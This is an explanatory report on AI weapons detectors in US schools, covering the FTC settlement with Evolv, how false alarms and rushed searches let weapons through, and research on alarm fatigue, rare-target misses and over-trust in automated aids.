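The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the agreed terms, which a federal magistrate judge approved on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from the facts needed to establish jurisdiction. The FTC never had to prove its allegation that the scanner had failed to detect weapons, though DataGuidance writes that the agency "held" this.

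The order covers ten kinds of claims about any Evolv product, including detection accuracy, false alarm rates, screening speed, labour costs and test results. Evolv may still make these claims if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence that they are true. For example, it could advertise a 70 percent labour saving if sound studies supported it. EFF incorrectly says that the company can no longer make statements on these subjects.

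The evidence must come from tests or other expert work that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession. Evolv must keep copies of its advertisements and records of customer complaints, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check what its salespeople say. A district relying on Evolv's claims today has better legal protection than Utica had in 2022, but the order doesn't require Evolv to publish its evidence or show it to schools, so the district still has to ask to see it.

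Some schools that had bought or contracted for Express between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 could also cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice from Evolv. The order excluded any school or district that had piloted the scanner for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after its first. The first and third exclusions removed buyers who had some experience of the scanner before committing to it or expanding its use. The right to cancel therefore went mainly to smaller buyers who had relied more heavily on Evolv's word.

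Utica, the FTC's best-known example of a misled school district, probably had no right to cancel its contract under the order. The BBC dates the purchase to March 2022, just before the eligible period began, though the district may have signed the contract later.

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case, but two of them disagreed publicly about the cancellations. The agency had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek injunctions against present or future violations. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that this section doesn't allow the agency to recover money for past violations. Ferguson thought the cancellation right was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had allegedly won by deception. Schools would get no refund for past payments.

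*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) supported the complaint but argued that the FTC was rewriting contracts that gave schools no right to cancel. Holyoak compared the schools to a customer whom a car dealer has deceived into buying an extended warranty. In her view, the FTC could use Section 13(b) to stop the dealer from deceiving future buyers, but not to release that customer from the purchase. Her position would have kept every school in its existing contract, even if it had hired very few searchers because it relied on the advertising.

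The cancellation period closed on 30 March 2025, according to Evolv's annual report filed in March 2026. The report's description of the order does not include the number of cancellations. If all the eligible customers had cancelled, Evolv would have lost about 4 percent of its annual recurring revenue, based on a figure it had given earlier.

Cera and Koppelman found several districts that intended to stay with Evolv, but some may not have been eligible to leave. Jefferson County, in Kentucky, said nothing had changed. According to Louisville Public Media, in November 2023 the district had only recently agreed to buy its scanners, which probably put it outside the eligible period.

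The order doesn't require schools to change how they search. Schools learned from the notice that the FTC considered some of Evolv's marketing claims misleading, but not which weapons the scanner might miss or whether to search more students. A school that wanted to keep its contract didn't have to do anything, so it could continue with an alarm-only protocol based on the old claims, even though Evolv could no longer make those claims without evidence.

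Investors may recover more from the dispute than schools have. Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle a class action in which shareholders accused it of misleading them about its revenue and how well its products worked. Insurers are to pay most of it. A court gave the settlement preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for 24 September. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was still investigating the company's marketing in August 2026.

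### Evolv's defence

Evolv describes the FTC case as a dispute about wording. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Mike Ellenbogen, then interim chief executive, said the inquiry concerned "past marketing language", not the system's ability to add value to security operations. The company also said the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*.

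This describes the legal case fairly, since the FTC charged Evolv with deceptive marketing and did not try to ban the scanner. It describes the alleged facts much less convincingly. If Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, a school would naturally see that as a problem with the scanner's effectiveness.

Peter George wrote that Evolv keeps its marketing unspecific to avoid helping people who want to do harm, and that it explains the system's limitations privately to customers and prospective buyers. The security reason is real, and some customers support his account. The security director in Niagara Falls told Cera and Koppelman that Evolv had been "nothing but forthright", and his counterpart in Madera, California, said the company had told him about limitations at certain settings. Nolan's account suggests that Utica learned of the limitations only after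 the stabbing. All three accounts may be accurate, in which case the quality of a school's search protocol depended partly on what its salesperson disclosed.

Madera's director had law-enforcement professionals walk through the scanners with a wide range of weapons before he was satisfied. Rio Rancho, in New Mexico, says its security staff routinely test its scanners' accuracy and that the results have exceeded expectations. These tests are better reasons for confidence than an advertisement, though neither district gave a hit rate.

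Evolv reports that its scanners found more than 8,000 firearms and knives in the first half of 2026. In November 2024, its scanners detected guns that students tried to bring into schools in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Kentucky. These cases are strong evidence that the scanners find some guns that a school with no screening would have missed. They don't show what share of guns the scanners find, or whether older metal detectors with the same number of staff would have done better.

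Other customers point to declines in weapons found or in weapons-related incidents. Prince William County detected no firearms in its first school year with Evolv, and it found 72 percent fewer other weapons than the year before. In Alexandria, Virginia, weapons-related incidents fell by 71 percent at secondary schools during a pilot. Students may well have left weapons at home because of the scanners, but a fall in the number of weapons found could also mean that more were getting through undetected. A district that never checks the people its scanner clears can't easily tell which happened.

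Cera and Koppelman's article is the fullest collection of favourable accounts, but its publisher, Hunterbrook Media, had a conflict of interest. An affiliated investment fund held Evolv stock when the article came out and stood to gain if the price rose.

### What Evolv claims now

Evolv had begun to soften its language before the FTC acted. In October 2022, its homepage advertised "Weapons-Free Zones". The BBC found that after the Utica stabbing, the company changed this to "Safe Zones" and later to "Safer Zones". An Evolv brochure for schools (2025) uses the phrase "safer experiences". In the August 2026 filing, the company says it designed its products to help create safer environments while maintaining efficient visitor flow.

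Other sellers appear to be making similar changes. An analyst named Ermolaev told the Dallas Observer that companies were under growing pressure to pull back marketing that had been misleading for some time.

Evolv has become more open about the work it leaves to people. On its web page for schools, it says that security technologies, including weapons detection, "are not foolproof" and that staff and students must learn new protocols. In its 2026 sales document and small print, it acknowledges that a higher setting brings more alarms and that throughput depends partly on staff. This information is much more useful to a planner than a promise to cut labour costs by 70 percent.

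Schools still can't estimate from Evolv's newer claims how many weapons the scanner will miss. "Safer" is hard to disprove and has no number attached, and the sales document still lists alarm rates without hit rates. Evolv also continues to promote convenience. In the August 2026 filing, it says it designed its walk-through scanner and bag scanner to improve operational efficiency when used together, through "better threat identification and alarm performance", but it gives no figure for either.

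Evolv's sales have grown. The FTC counted more than 800 schools with Express scanners in its 2024 complaint, Evolv's 2025 brochure lists more than 1,300 school buildings, and the company now reports more than 1,900. Its total revenue rose by about a third between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026. Schools evidently find the scanner useful enough to keep buying it, but few can measure its hit rate, so sales are a poor guide to how many human checks schools can safely give up.

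The 2025 brochure also advertises a feature that lets security managers change a scanner's settings remotely in real time. This could help a school respond quickly to a threat, but it also lets someone in an office greatly increase the number of students who need searching without adding searchers at the door.

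## What goes wrong in the search after an alarm

A weapon that sets off a school's detector can still get in, even if the school has enough searchers. Somebody has to stop the right student, look in the right place and recognise the object, usually after many searches that found nothing.

### From the alarm to the release

In 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, planned to put three people at each Evolv checkpoint. According to Louisville Public Media, one would pass laptops and similar devices around the scanner, one would watch the video for alarms, and one would do secondary screening, such as pat-downs. The plan assigned the searches to a teacher or an administrator, but WDRB, a local television station, reports that only administrators do them in practice and that each school has two to five lanes.

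After an alarm, the operator first has to match the picture on the tablet to a student who is still walking. Evolv (2026) advertises that a two-lane system can screen up to 4,000 people an hour. At that rate, someone enters each lane every 1.8 seconds, so one or two more students may have come through by the time the operator looks up.

Evolv's *Download Our Education Resources Kit* argues that directing staff to the person who set off the alarm reduces "the need for human discretion and the risk for potential bias". This is an advantage over having a guard choose whom to stop based on appearance. But staff still use discretion during the search, when they decide how much of the bag to open and how hard to look.

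The searcher takes the student aside, finds the object that set off the alarm and decides whether school rules allow it. Districts differ in how sure the searcher must be before letting the student go. Searchers in Commerce may accept the student's explanation. MSD Washington Township uses a second scan and a hand-held detector, which take much longer but don't depend on what the student says.

### Searches that found a gun

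An Evolv scanner at Lilburn Middle School in Gwinnett County, Georgia, raised an alarm over a backpack as a student arrived one morning. School police and administrators took a loaded handgun from it and arrested the student at the entrance, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Student arrested with gun at Lilburn Middle School*. On 5 March 2026, a student's backpack set off the detector at Ballard High School in Louisville, and staff found a gun inside, according to WDRB (2026). Police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old the next day after a detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack, according to Blad. At Pleasure Ridge Park High School, also in Louisville, the scanner found a gun in a student's backpack during a practice run before regular screening began, according to WDRB.

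These cases show that the two stages can work together as intended. The Ballard student arrived late, in the early afternoon, when staff probably had no queue and could search carefully. The cases don't show how often such searches succeed, because schools announce the guns that staff find. If a searcher overlooks a gun after a correct alarm, the school will probably record a false alarm and so count the searcher's mistake as the detector's in its statistics.

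A correct alarm also brings the searcher within reach of an armed student. In IPVM's *Weapon Detectors Won't Stop Planned Attacks, Warns K-12 School Shooting Database Founder* (2023), the database's founder, David Riedman, says schools need separate trained staff who can isolate the student immediately. He cites a 2023 case at Denver's East High School, where a student shot two administrators who were searching him. No detector had prompted that search, which was part of a daily security plan for that student. But the danger to an untrained searcher is the same, and Louisville also has administrators do the searching. Riedman opposes weapons detectors in schools altogether, but schools that want them have just as much reason to follow this advice.

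### Searching only the marked area

Evolv calls the mark on the tablet the "Red Box" and says it gives staff "clear, objective guidance on who and where to search". The company also says it can reduce the need for invasive top-to-bottom searches. A student whose side pocket set off the alarm may have to open only that pocket.

If narrowing the search cut each one from a minute to 15 seconds, an average Baltimore school would save nearly two hours of staff time every morning. A narrow search is also easier to defend legally. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the US Supreme Court required the scope of a school search to be reasonably related to its purpose and not excessively intrusive.

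But staff will find the weapon this way only if the software has marked the right place. Let m be the chance that it has, and s the chance that the searcher finds a weapon when looking in the right place. The chance that a search limited to the box finds the weapon is then

S = m·s

Suppose a limited search finds 98 percent of weapons when the box is in the right place, and an unhurried search of the student and the whole bag finds 95 percent. The limited search matches the full search only if the box is in the right place 97 percent of the time. If staff are so rushed that full searches find only 80 percent of weapons, the box needs to be right 82 percent of the time. A school with too few searchers therefore has more reason to rely on the box than a school with time to spare. These percentages are all assumed, and Evolv's descriptions of the Red Box don't include a figure for how often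 it is in the right place.

The formula is slightly too pessimistic, because a sensible searcher who finds nothing in the marked area that could have caused the alarm will look elsewhere. The harder case is a searcher who finds a harmless object there and stops. Schools can guard against this by removing the object and scanning the student and bag again.

### What observers saw in New York

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group, and the trade publication IPVM watched Evolv scanners in New York at three museums, a performing arts venue, a sports stadium and, for comparison, a bowling alley. S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* reports that the scanners raised alarms on one visitor in four, and on up to 54 percent of visitors on rainy days. Umbrellas, a known cause of alarms, are a likely reason for the higher rate. The report also says that operators "routinely ignored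 alarms or responded with only a cursory check".

Both groups are critics of Evolv. S.T.O.P.'s research director calls the technology "a scam" in the press release for the report (S.T.O.P., 2024). IPVM, which handled the survey methods and engineering analysis, had earlier accused the company of colluding to hide test failures. The published summary doesn't say how many visitors the observers watched, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for either percentage.

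The groups also say that none of the visitors who set off alarms had a weapon. They can't have known this if operators were ignoring alarms or barely checking them.

Other records make the rate of one in four believable. At Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx, Evolv scanners raised just over 50,000 alarms on 194,000 people in seven months, or about 26 percent, according to documents obtained by Hell Gate. Schools in Baltimore and Dorchester County had similar rates. The rate was much lower in the police trial in the subway, with false alarms on 4.29 percent of scans, so the scanner's alarm rate is not fixed.

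The claim about the operators has less support because it rests on this one set of observations, but it is plausible given how many people they would have had to check. If 1,000 visitors arrive in an hour and a quarter set off an alarm, one operator who spends 15 seconds on each can check 240 of the 250. At a 54 percent alarm rate, the same operator would have 540 people to check, and more than half would have to walk on unchecked or wait in a growing queue.

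S.T.O.P. says it asked Evolv and the venues for comment and that the venues declined or didn't reply. It reports no answer from Evolv. Before the report appeared, Evolv had already said in general terms that customers test the scanners and assess their limitations before choosing them. Even if they do, a test before purchase can't show whether operators still check alarms properly months later.

### Why people stop responding to alarms

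Operators may ignore alarms because they have no time or because they no longer believe them. In the Dallas Observer's *Schools Across North Texas Use Weapons Detection Systems. But Do They Work?*, IPVM researcher Nikita Ermolaev raises the second possibility, known as alarm fatigue. He says operators don't give each alarm enough attention because so many are false.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted participants with alarms during a demanding computer task. Participants had to decide whether to respond to each alarm. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 25 to 75 percent. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to that share, so when three-quarters of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly three-quarters of them. The rest responded to nearly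 all the alarms or nearly none.

People who respond to alarms only as often as the alarms are true are doing what psychologists call *probability matching*, which is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true, nobody can tell which ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm will be right 75 percent of the time. Someone who responds to a random three-quarters of them will be right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

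At a school entrance, missing a weapon is far worse than searching someone needlessly. At one weapon per 1,750 alarms, as in Baltimore's trial, one-minute searches add up to about 29 hours per weapon, which most schools would think worthwhile. A person who matched responses to those odds would search almost nobody. Staff are unlikely to go that far, because school rules usually require a search after each alarm and the experiment did not include alarms that were so rarely true. But they may well search less carefully or more slowly. Getty, Swets, Pickett and colleagues found in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that people took longer to react to warnings that were less likely to be true.

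Experienced professionals don't always behave this way. Wickens, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close together, about 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true warnings or responded to them more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

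Controllers can compare a warning with what they see on their radar screens, so they can ignore a false one without much risk. A school operator has only a photograph with a box on it and can't see into a closed backpack. Controllers also receive about as many true warnings as false ones, while a school searcher may go weeks without a true alarm. The study is therefore good evidence that training and independent information can prevent alarm fatigue, but schools rarely have much of either.

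### Why searchers miss rare weapons

Searchers who respond to every alarm may still miss what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, somewhat like X-ray images of luggage, and varied how often a tool was present.

| Share of images with a tool | Share of tools missed |
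|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The volunteers stopped searching sooner when few images contained a tool, because they had learned that a quick "no" was nearly always correct.

Fleck and Mitroff questioned this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). When they let participants take back their last answer, the effect disappeared, which suggested that people had often seen the target but pressed the "no" key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe report in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009) that volunteers given the same chance in a harder search of simulated baggage still failed to notice many rare targets. Hasty key presses therefore explain only some of the misses.

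The effect also occurs in trained screeners. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and colleagues (2013) tested 125 US airport officers at the end of their training. The officers searched images of simulated bags, first with threats in at most 5 percent of them and later in half. They found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. When the researchers made threats rare again, the officers did better than they had at the start, so a short period of frequent threats with feedback seems to help, at least for a while.

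These officers were new to the job, but experienced breast-screening radiologists show a similar effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists read only those 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. The second reading was also a test session rather than daily work, which could explain part of the difference.

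An earlier study of doctors, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette, Armfield and colleagues, 2003), varied the share of chest images showing disease from 2 to 28 percent and found no significant change in accuracy. It measured accuracy by how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases at all levels of caution. If rare disease mainly makes readers more reluctant to call an image abnormal, as Wolfe's later work suggests, this measure would barely change even though readers missed more cases.

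A school searcher sees only students who have set off an alarm, so the detector's positive predictive value corresponds to the share of images with a tool. It was about 0.06 percent in Baltimore's trial and 0.4 percent in Dorchester County, both below the lowest level in the 2005 experiment. If searchers there missed 30 percent of the weapons that a detector with a 92 percent hit rate flagged, staff would find only 64 percent of the weapons that students brought. But none of these experiments measured hand searches, and opening a bag is different from looking at a picture.

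Searchers may do better if the school asks them to find the object that caused the alarm instead of asking whether there is a weapon. The answer to the weapon question is almost always no, but searchers looking for the cause of the alarm should find something nearly every time, whether it is a gun or a glasses case. The red box could help by pointing to a particular object. This is a plausible way to reduce the effect, but it needs testing on real bag searches, and it won't work if operators let students through without identifying the object.

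Covert tests at US airports have shown that trained staff can fail at this stage too. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one of the reported attempts, an alarm sounded but the pat-down that followed missed the item, though a single case can't show how often pat-downs fail.

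TSA retrained its officers, but in 2017 the department's inspector general found further weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. The detailed results are classified, but ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80 percent, which would be an improvement on 2015 if the tests were comparable. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that TSA had not formally resolved any of nine vulnerabilities that covert tests had identified.

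### How schools cope with too many alarms

The simplest way to reduce searches is to keep harmless metal away from the scanner. Manual RedEye, the student newspaper of duPont Manual High School in Louisville, reports that the principal ordered a little over 2,000 plastic binders so every student could replace a metal one. Columbia Public Schools, which uses OPENGATE detectors, has students take their Chromebooks out of their backpacks and recommends plastic water bottles. It also suggests that visitors leave unnecessary bags in their cars to avoid a search. These measures are somewhat inconvenient for students, but they let staff spend more time on the remaining alarms.

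Students in Charlotte-Mecklenburg hold their Chromebooks overhead, which can shorten a search by ruling out an obvious cause of the alarm. The practice becomes risky if the operator assumes that a visible laptop fully explains the alarm and skips the search.

Schools can also search less thoroughly or let some students go unsearched. The Dallas Observer, citing The Intercept, reports that false alarms slowed students down in California's Hemet Unified School District and that Evolv's solution was to let the students proceed. Whether staff checked them first is unclear from this short second-hand account. If they didn't, the alarms had no effect. Evolv's advice is hard to reconcile with its statement to the Dallas Observer that technology "paired with trained people and processes" is central to security.

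Pinellas County, Florida, ended its trial of detectors at two high schools after ten days because students and parents complained about long lines and false alarms. The trial had started on 7 April and was meant to last until the end of the school year. According to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system*, officials concluded that they needed more trained staff and had to adjust the detectors' sensitivity. They dropped the idea of a large-scale rollout and considered buying two units to use at random. The trial allowed the district to learn how many staff it needed before committing to a larger purchase.

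Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania also stopped at the trial stage with Wi-AI, a CurvePoint system that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (18 November 2026) reports that the system kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said the system was "not near 95%".

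The school could not have estimated the number of searches from that target. If fewer than one student in a hundred has a weapon, a system that never raises an alarm is more than 99 percent accurate, even though it finds no weapons. Holtzman would have needed separate targets for the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said Hempfield was a testing site "rather than an operational deployment", although the word "disables" in TechSpot's headline may suggest that the school switched off a working security system. The school had planned to introduce the system in late September, and CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* describes the launch as on hold. Smith blamed "environmental challenges" for the system's unreliability, and the district said it was open to testing the technology again.

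Wi-AI would also have made the search harder to organise. Its sensors work without cameras, and it notifies staff by text, email or a dashboard. Unless someone was watching at the door, staff would have had to work out which student had set off the alarm and then find that student inside the building.

Hempfield kept the OPENGATE walk-through detectors it already used. It has also approved buying five more for its elementary schools with about $121,000 from a federal grant, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District to install weapon detection systems in elementary schools*. In its statement, the district doesn't say who will search the children when a detector raises an alarm.

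## How claimed accuracy changes the care people take

School staff usually hear a claim about a detector's accuracy before they handle their first alarm, from a sales talk, a training session or the district's letter to parents. If they believe a high accuracy figure, they may check less carefully. Experience can correct them later, but only if they learn of the detector's mistakes. Psychologists have studied both effects, mostly with volunteers at computers and sometimes with airport screeners and radiologists.

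### Trust in alarms and trust in silence

*Trust calibration* is the fit between how much people trust a machine and how well it performs. Over-trust and distrust are both failures of calibration. At a checkpoint, distrust means dismissing alarms that deserve a search. The same person can make both mistakes on the same day by searching carelessly after alarms (too little compliance) and assuming that anyone who doesn't set off an alarm is unarmed (too much reliance).

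Suppose one student in 5,000 carries a weapon, and a detector catches 50 percent of armed students and falsely flags 5 percent of unarmed ones. About one alarm in 500 is real, and about one cleared student in 9,500 is armed. If the detector caught 90 percent with the same false alarm rate, about one alarm in 280 would be real and one cleared student in 47,500 would be armed. A cleared student would be five times less likely to be armed, but an alarm would be less than twice as likely to be real. Staff who are told only that a detector is "very accurate" can't work out either probability.

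False alarms mainly lower staff's compliance, or willingness to act on an alarm, while misses mainly lower their reliance, or trust in a silent scan. A search that turns up only a glasses case gives staff a reason to doubt the next alarm, but not a silent scan. A weapon found in a classroom gives them a reason to look harder at people the detector has cleared.

Compliance (acting on a machine's alarms) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) are not fully separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid that tended to miss faults seemed to affect only reliance, but one that tended to raise false alarms affected both. People apparently form a general opinion of a machine as well as separate opinions of its alarms and the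 absence of alarms.

At a school, this spillover could make staff more careful if a scanner that alarms on every glasses case also led them to doubt it when it doesn't alarm. But someone could just as easily conclude that such a sensitive detector can't be missing much. Evolv encourages that conclusion by describing false alarms as evidence that the system is looking for weapons.

### Experiments that changed the stated accuracy

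For *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same model predictions for the same 40 cases, so the groups differed only in what they were told about accuracy and whether they earned a bonus for correct answers.

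Workers told that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more often than the others. Those given no figure behaved much like those told 60 or 70 percent, so a high claim made people less cautious than no claim. The effect was modest, with the stated accuracy explaining about 6 percent of the variation in how often workers switched from their own answer to the model's (η² = 0.061).

After 20 cases, each worker saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent. In the remaining 20 cases, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4 percent of the variation. Seeing the true scores once had removed about three-quarters of the effect. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, although the stakes are far higher when a screener could miss a gun.

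In a second experiment, with 757 workers, the researchers varied the accuracy that workers saw the model achieve. When workers saw it score 100 percent, it still mattered whether they had first been told it was 60 or 90 percent accurate. When they saw it score only 55 percent, the claim no longer had a detectable effect. A third experiment, with 1,042 workers, used a wider gap between the claims, 50 versus 90 percent, and the claim still had an effect after workers saw a score of 55 percent. Poor results can therefore greatly weaken the effect of a high claim without eliminating it.

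In all ten groups of the first experiment, workers agreed with the model more often after feedback showed them its score and their own. This included workers who had been told the model was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent. The most likely reason is that most workers saw they had done worse than the model. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had done at least as well.

All of this happened in one sitting. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) ran one experiment over two days and another over four. Volunteers did two tasks at once with the help of an automated aid that was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers described it as 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable.

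Volunteers who were told the aid was 90 percent reliable judged its reliability accurately after the first day, while those who were told 60 percent underrated it until the end. But the figure they were told made little difference to how much they used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or increased as they gained experience.

The two papers measured the effect of a claim at different points, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether it changes behaviour. Yin and colleagues found most of their effect before anyone had seen any results, while Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave volunteers days of practice with an aid that was wrong a quarter of the time. Both results fit the view that an inflated claim is most harmful early on and that people correct for it fairly quickly when mistakes are frequent and visible. On this view, people would correct more readily for a scanner's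 false alarms, which are frequent and visible, than for its misses, which are rare and hard to see.

Even good feedback may not keep people's trust in line with a detector's reliability. In an experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on how well they did with an aid whose reliability changed over time. Their trust depended on how reliable the aid was at the start, then declined in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. If a school adjusts its scanner's sensitivity in November, staff may therefore still judge the scanner by how it worked in September.

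### Airport screeners and radiologists

Trained staff might resist a false claim or a false alarm better than online workers do. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport security screeners a simulated X-ray task and varied the reliability of the automated explosives detector that helped them.

The screeners complied less when the positive predictive value was lower. With a false alarm rate of 20 percent and a positive predictive value of 0.3, they ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. Screeners are least likely to recognise these threats on their own, so they lost the detector's help where they needed it most. If a detector caught 90 percent of such threats and screeners dismissed half of the true alarms, the checkpoint would stop about 45 percent of the threats through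 alarms.

For the positive predictive value to be 0.3 with that false alarm rate, at least 8 percent of the bags in the experiment must have contained threats, far more than at real checkpoints. In Baltimore's school trial, the positive predictive value was about 500 times lower. If screeners ignored so many true alarms when three in ten alarms were real, school staff have even more reason to stop believing theirs. But the screeners had to decide from an image, while most school rules require staff to open the bag.

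Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when the positive predictive value is below 0.5. The values in Baltimore, Dorchester County and the New York subway were all far below that. The researchers also warn against describing a detector by its accuracy alone, and prefer to use the positive predictive value together with d′, which measures how well the detector separates threats from harmless items. In the two-curve model of a scanner's settings, d′ is the distance between the curves.

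Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions could mislead even very experienced radiologists, who have much more training than most school searchers. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

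| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large differences compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so they include both the help radiologists got from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones. The design also resembles a sales demonstration, since radiologists saw a short run of correct answers before any mistakes. A principal who watches a scanner catch every item in a demonstration likewise learns little about how often it will fail.

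*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study, found a sharper difference between experts and beginners. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. Both studies suggest that experience offers some protection, but 30 readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune, especially given Dratsch's results.

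In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants with a highly reliable aid made better use of its advice and decided faster than those with a less reliable one, and they were no worse at rejecting wrong advice. High reliability therefore need not lead to over-trust. However, the experiment compared aids by how well they worked, not by what a seller had claimed for them.

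Teachers and administrators who search students are more like the inexperienced readers than the experts. But a radiologist who suspects that the AI is wrong can usually only look at the same image again, while a searcher can take the object out of the bag. A searcher is therefore unlikely to mistake a glasses case for a gun because of a false alarm. The greater danger is that she won't search a bag because the scanner didn't raise an alarm.

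### When two people check

A school might add a second checker to try to compensate for over-trust. How much this helps depends on whether each person still works as carefully as before. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, define *social loafing* as putting less individual effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which 46 volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant and had to monitor an automated process as one of three tasks. One group worked alone. The researchers told another group that a second crew member would monitor the same process in parallel. They told a third group the same thing, and added that they would track each person's monitoring and report it back to them. Volunteers who expected a partner but no individual feedback cross-checked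 the automation significantly less than the other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

Cymek pursued the question in two further experiments. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports that two people checking a system catch no more problems than one if both neglect the task.

How much slack a pair can afford is a matter of arithmetic. If each of two people independently finds a share p of the weapons, together they find

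1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose one careful searcher finds 80 percent of weapons. Two equally careful searchers find 96 percent between them. If each relaxes and finds only 60 percent, the pair still finds 84 percent, slightly more than one careful searcher alone. If each finds less than about 55 percent, the pair does worse than the single careful searcher. These figures assume that the two make unrelated mistakes. If both search only the area marked on the tablet, they will tend to miss the same weapons, and a second search will add much less.

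The loafing argument applies less to a checkpoint where each person has a separate job. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) predicts loafing in double inspection because supervisors can't easily assess each person's contribution and both people are doing the same work. Under Jefferson County's plan, only one of the three people at a checkpoint searched, so that person could not leave the work to another searcher.

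In a school with a detector, staff may rely on the machine as they would on a colleague. A teacher who notices a heavy pocket in the corridor may assume that the scanner has already dealt with it. The comparison is only suggestive, because researchers have tested two people monitoring one machine more directly than they have tested this situation.

### What staff can learn at the door

In the experiments with speed daters, people saw on a screen how often the model had been right. School staff get no such feedback about weapons the scanner misses. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people judge a model without this feedback.

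The researchers used the speed-dating task again, with 30 cases. The first 20 were cases on which most people feel confident, and the researchers made the model agree with the majority's answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of them. Participants were not told which answers were correct. The more often the model had agreed with their confident answers, the more they followed it in the last ten cases. In a second experiment, participants saw the model's overall score after the first 20 cases. After that, how much they followed the model depended mostly on the score rather than on earlier agreement.

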